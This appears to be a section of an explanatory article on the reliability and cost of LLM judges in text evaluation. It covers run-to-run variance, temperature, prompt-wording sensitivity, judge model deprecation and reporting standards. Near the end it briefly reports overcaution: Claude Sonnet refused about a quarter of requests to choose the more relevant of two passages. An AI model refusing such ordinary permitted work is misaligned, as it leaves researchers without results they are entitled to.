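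In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini score 58 answers individually from 1 to 10, 50 times each. Repeated scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives a single score a margin of error of about ±1.2. The average gap between two competing answers was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, so a single run would often rank them in the wrong order. Averaging 20 runs would reduce the margin to about ±0.26. The test was hard because nearly all the answers were good.

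Averages over many texts vary less than scores for single texts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times, and reported 95% intervals for the average scores that were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

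Much of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation was 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that switching off random sampling makes a judge less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it usually varies between runs. A majority vote of three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

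A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores either. When two scores are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference in the provider's computers can change which one the model outputs. In Yagubyan's pairwise tests at this temperature, GPT-4.1 mini changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions. The order of the answers seems to have varied between those runs, so order bias may explain some of the changes. The 2026 preprint *The Unreliable Judges*, by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, reports that scores varied more when researchers used models through a provider's interface or processed requests in batches.

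### Asking in different words

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on the wording of its prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions meant to ask for the same decision. In one of its four tasks, judges rated the coherence of 250 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows how often some of the judges gave a summary the same score twice.

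| Judge | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 64% |
| Mistral Medium | 98% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 62% |

Llama 3 8B would pass any test that only repeats the prompt, but rewording the prompt changed a third of its scores. Rewording made GLM-5.2 only slightly less consistent, because its scores already differed so often when the same prompt was repeated.

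Among judges that were steady enough to measure, rewording the instructions lowered agreement on coherence by an average of 18 percentage points. On the other three tasks, which had only two answers, the loss was between 3 and 6 points. Coherence was still the most affected when the researchers reduced its scale to two categories. However, no independent rater checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing. The test also used whole-number scores, so some of the changes may reflect shifts that would change G-Eval's weighted score only slightly.

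Prompt wording can also affect overall results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well LLM judges assess AI agents' use of software tools, reports that small changes to the prompt can move a judge's results by 1 to 5 percentage points. Changing the temperature moved them by at most 0.6 points.

### When the model changes or disappears

If a paper's summaries and references are public, anyone can recalculate ROUGE-1 for all the systems with one package, even if the original settings are missing. With the settings, they can also reproduce the published number, including any errors, so even the absurd 73.89 for Lead-3 can be reproduced exactly.

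An LLM judge's score may be impossible to reproduce, even with the published prompt, if the company hosting the model updates or withdraws it. A newer model from the same company isn't an exact replacement. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of 29 questions, so upgrading the judge would have changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

Saved answers from the old judge let others check how a team calculated its averages, but they can't be used to score a new system. To compare old and new systems fairly, researchers have to score the old outputs again with the new judge, which is possible only if someone kept those outputs.

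Open models reduce the risk that scores can't be reproduced, because researchers can keep a copy. They may also judge almost as well as closed models, since Bavaresco (2025) found only a small gap between GPT-4o and large open models in how well they matched human judgements. Reproducing a score still requires the same prompt and settings, and different hardware may produce slightly different scores.

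### The cost of scoring 1,000 summaries

ROUGE-1 costs almost nothing to run if the references already exist. The cost of a hosted judge depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. Suppose a team scores 1,000 summaries on four criteria, using a separate 1,000-token prompt, including the article, for each score. This takes 4,000 requests and 4 million input tokens.

*Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, gives past prices of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and $1.25 for a panel of smaller models. The table applies these prices to this example. Yagubyan needed eleven runs for a majority vote to match the verdict of 50 runs 95% of the time, and the original G-Eval sampled twenty answers from GPT-4.

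| Runs per criterion | Input tokens | GPT-4 Turbo | Panel of smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | $40 | $5 |
| 11 | 44 million | $440 | $55 |
| 20 | 80 million | $800 | $100 |

These prices are out of date, but the token counts still apply. A current judge's input cost is its price per million input tokens times 4, 44 or 80. Output adds little to the cost if the judge writes only a number. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each score, a single run produces 2 million output tokens, which would have cost another $60 with GPT-4 Turbo.

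ROUGE-1 can be more expensive than an LLM judge if nobody has written the references yet. Writing 1,000 references at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. The team can then reuse them for every system it tests, whereas a judge costs money each time.

### What a report should state

Most ROUGE-1 settings fit on one line, for example "ROUGE-1 F1, rouge-score 0.1.2, stemming on, stop words kept, one reference per article, CNN/Daily Mail test set 3.0.0". Researchers should also report how they split the text into words, whether they shortened any texts and, if there were several references, how they combined the scores. If they publish the candidate texts, others can repeat the calculation with different settings.

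An LLM judge needs a longer description:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs, or the model files if it is open
- the full prompt, including the rubric and any evaluation steps that a model wrote
- whether the judge saw the source, a reference or both
- the temperature, any reasoning setting and the number of runs
- how the team turned answers into scores, including the scale, any weighting by probability and any rescaling or calibration
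- how much the scores varied between runs and with at least one other wording of the prompt
- how well the scores agreed with human ratings of the same kind of text

The report should also include the judge's raw answers and state how unusable ones were handled. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet choose the more relevant of two passages, it refused about 25% of the requests and answered another 22% in the wrong format. Leaving those cases out, counting them as ties or asking again could each produce a different result.
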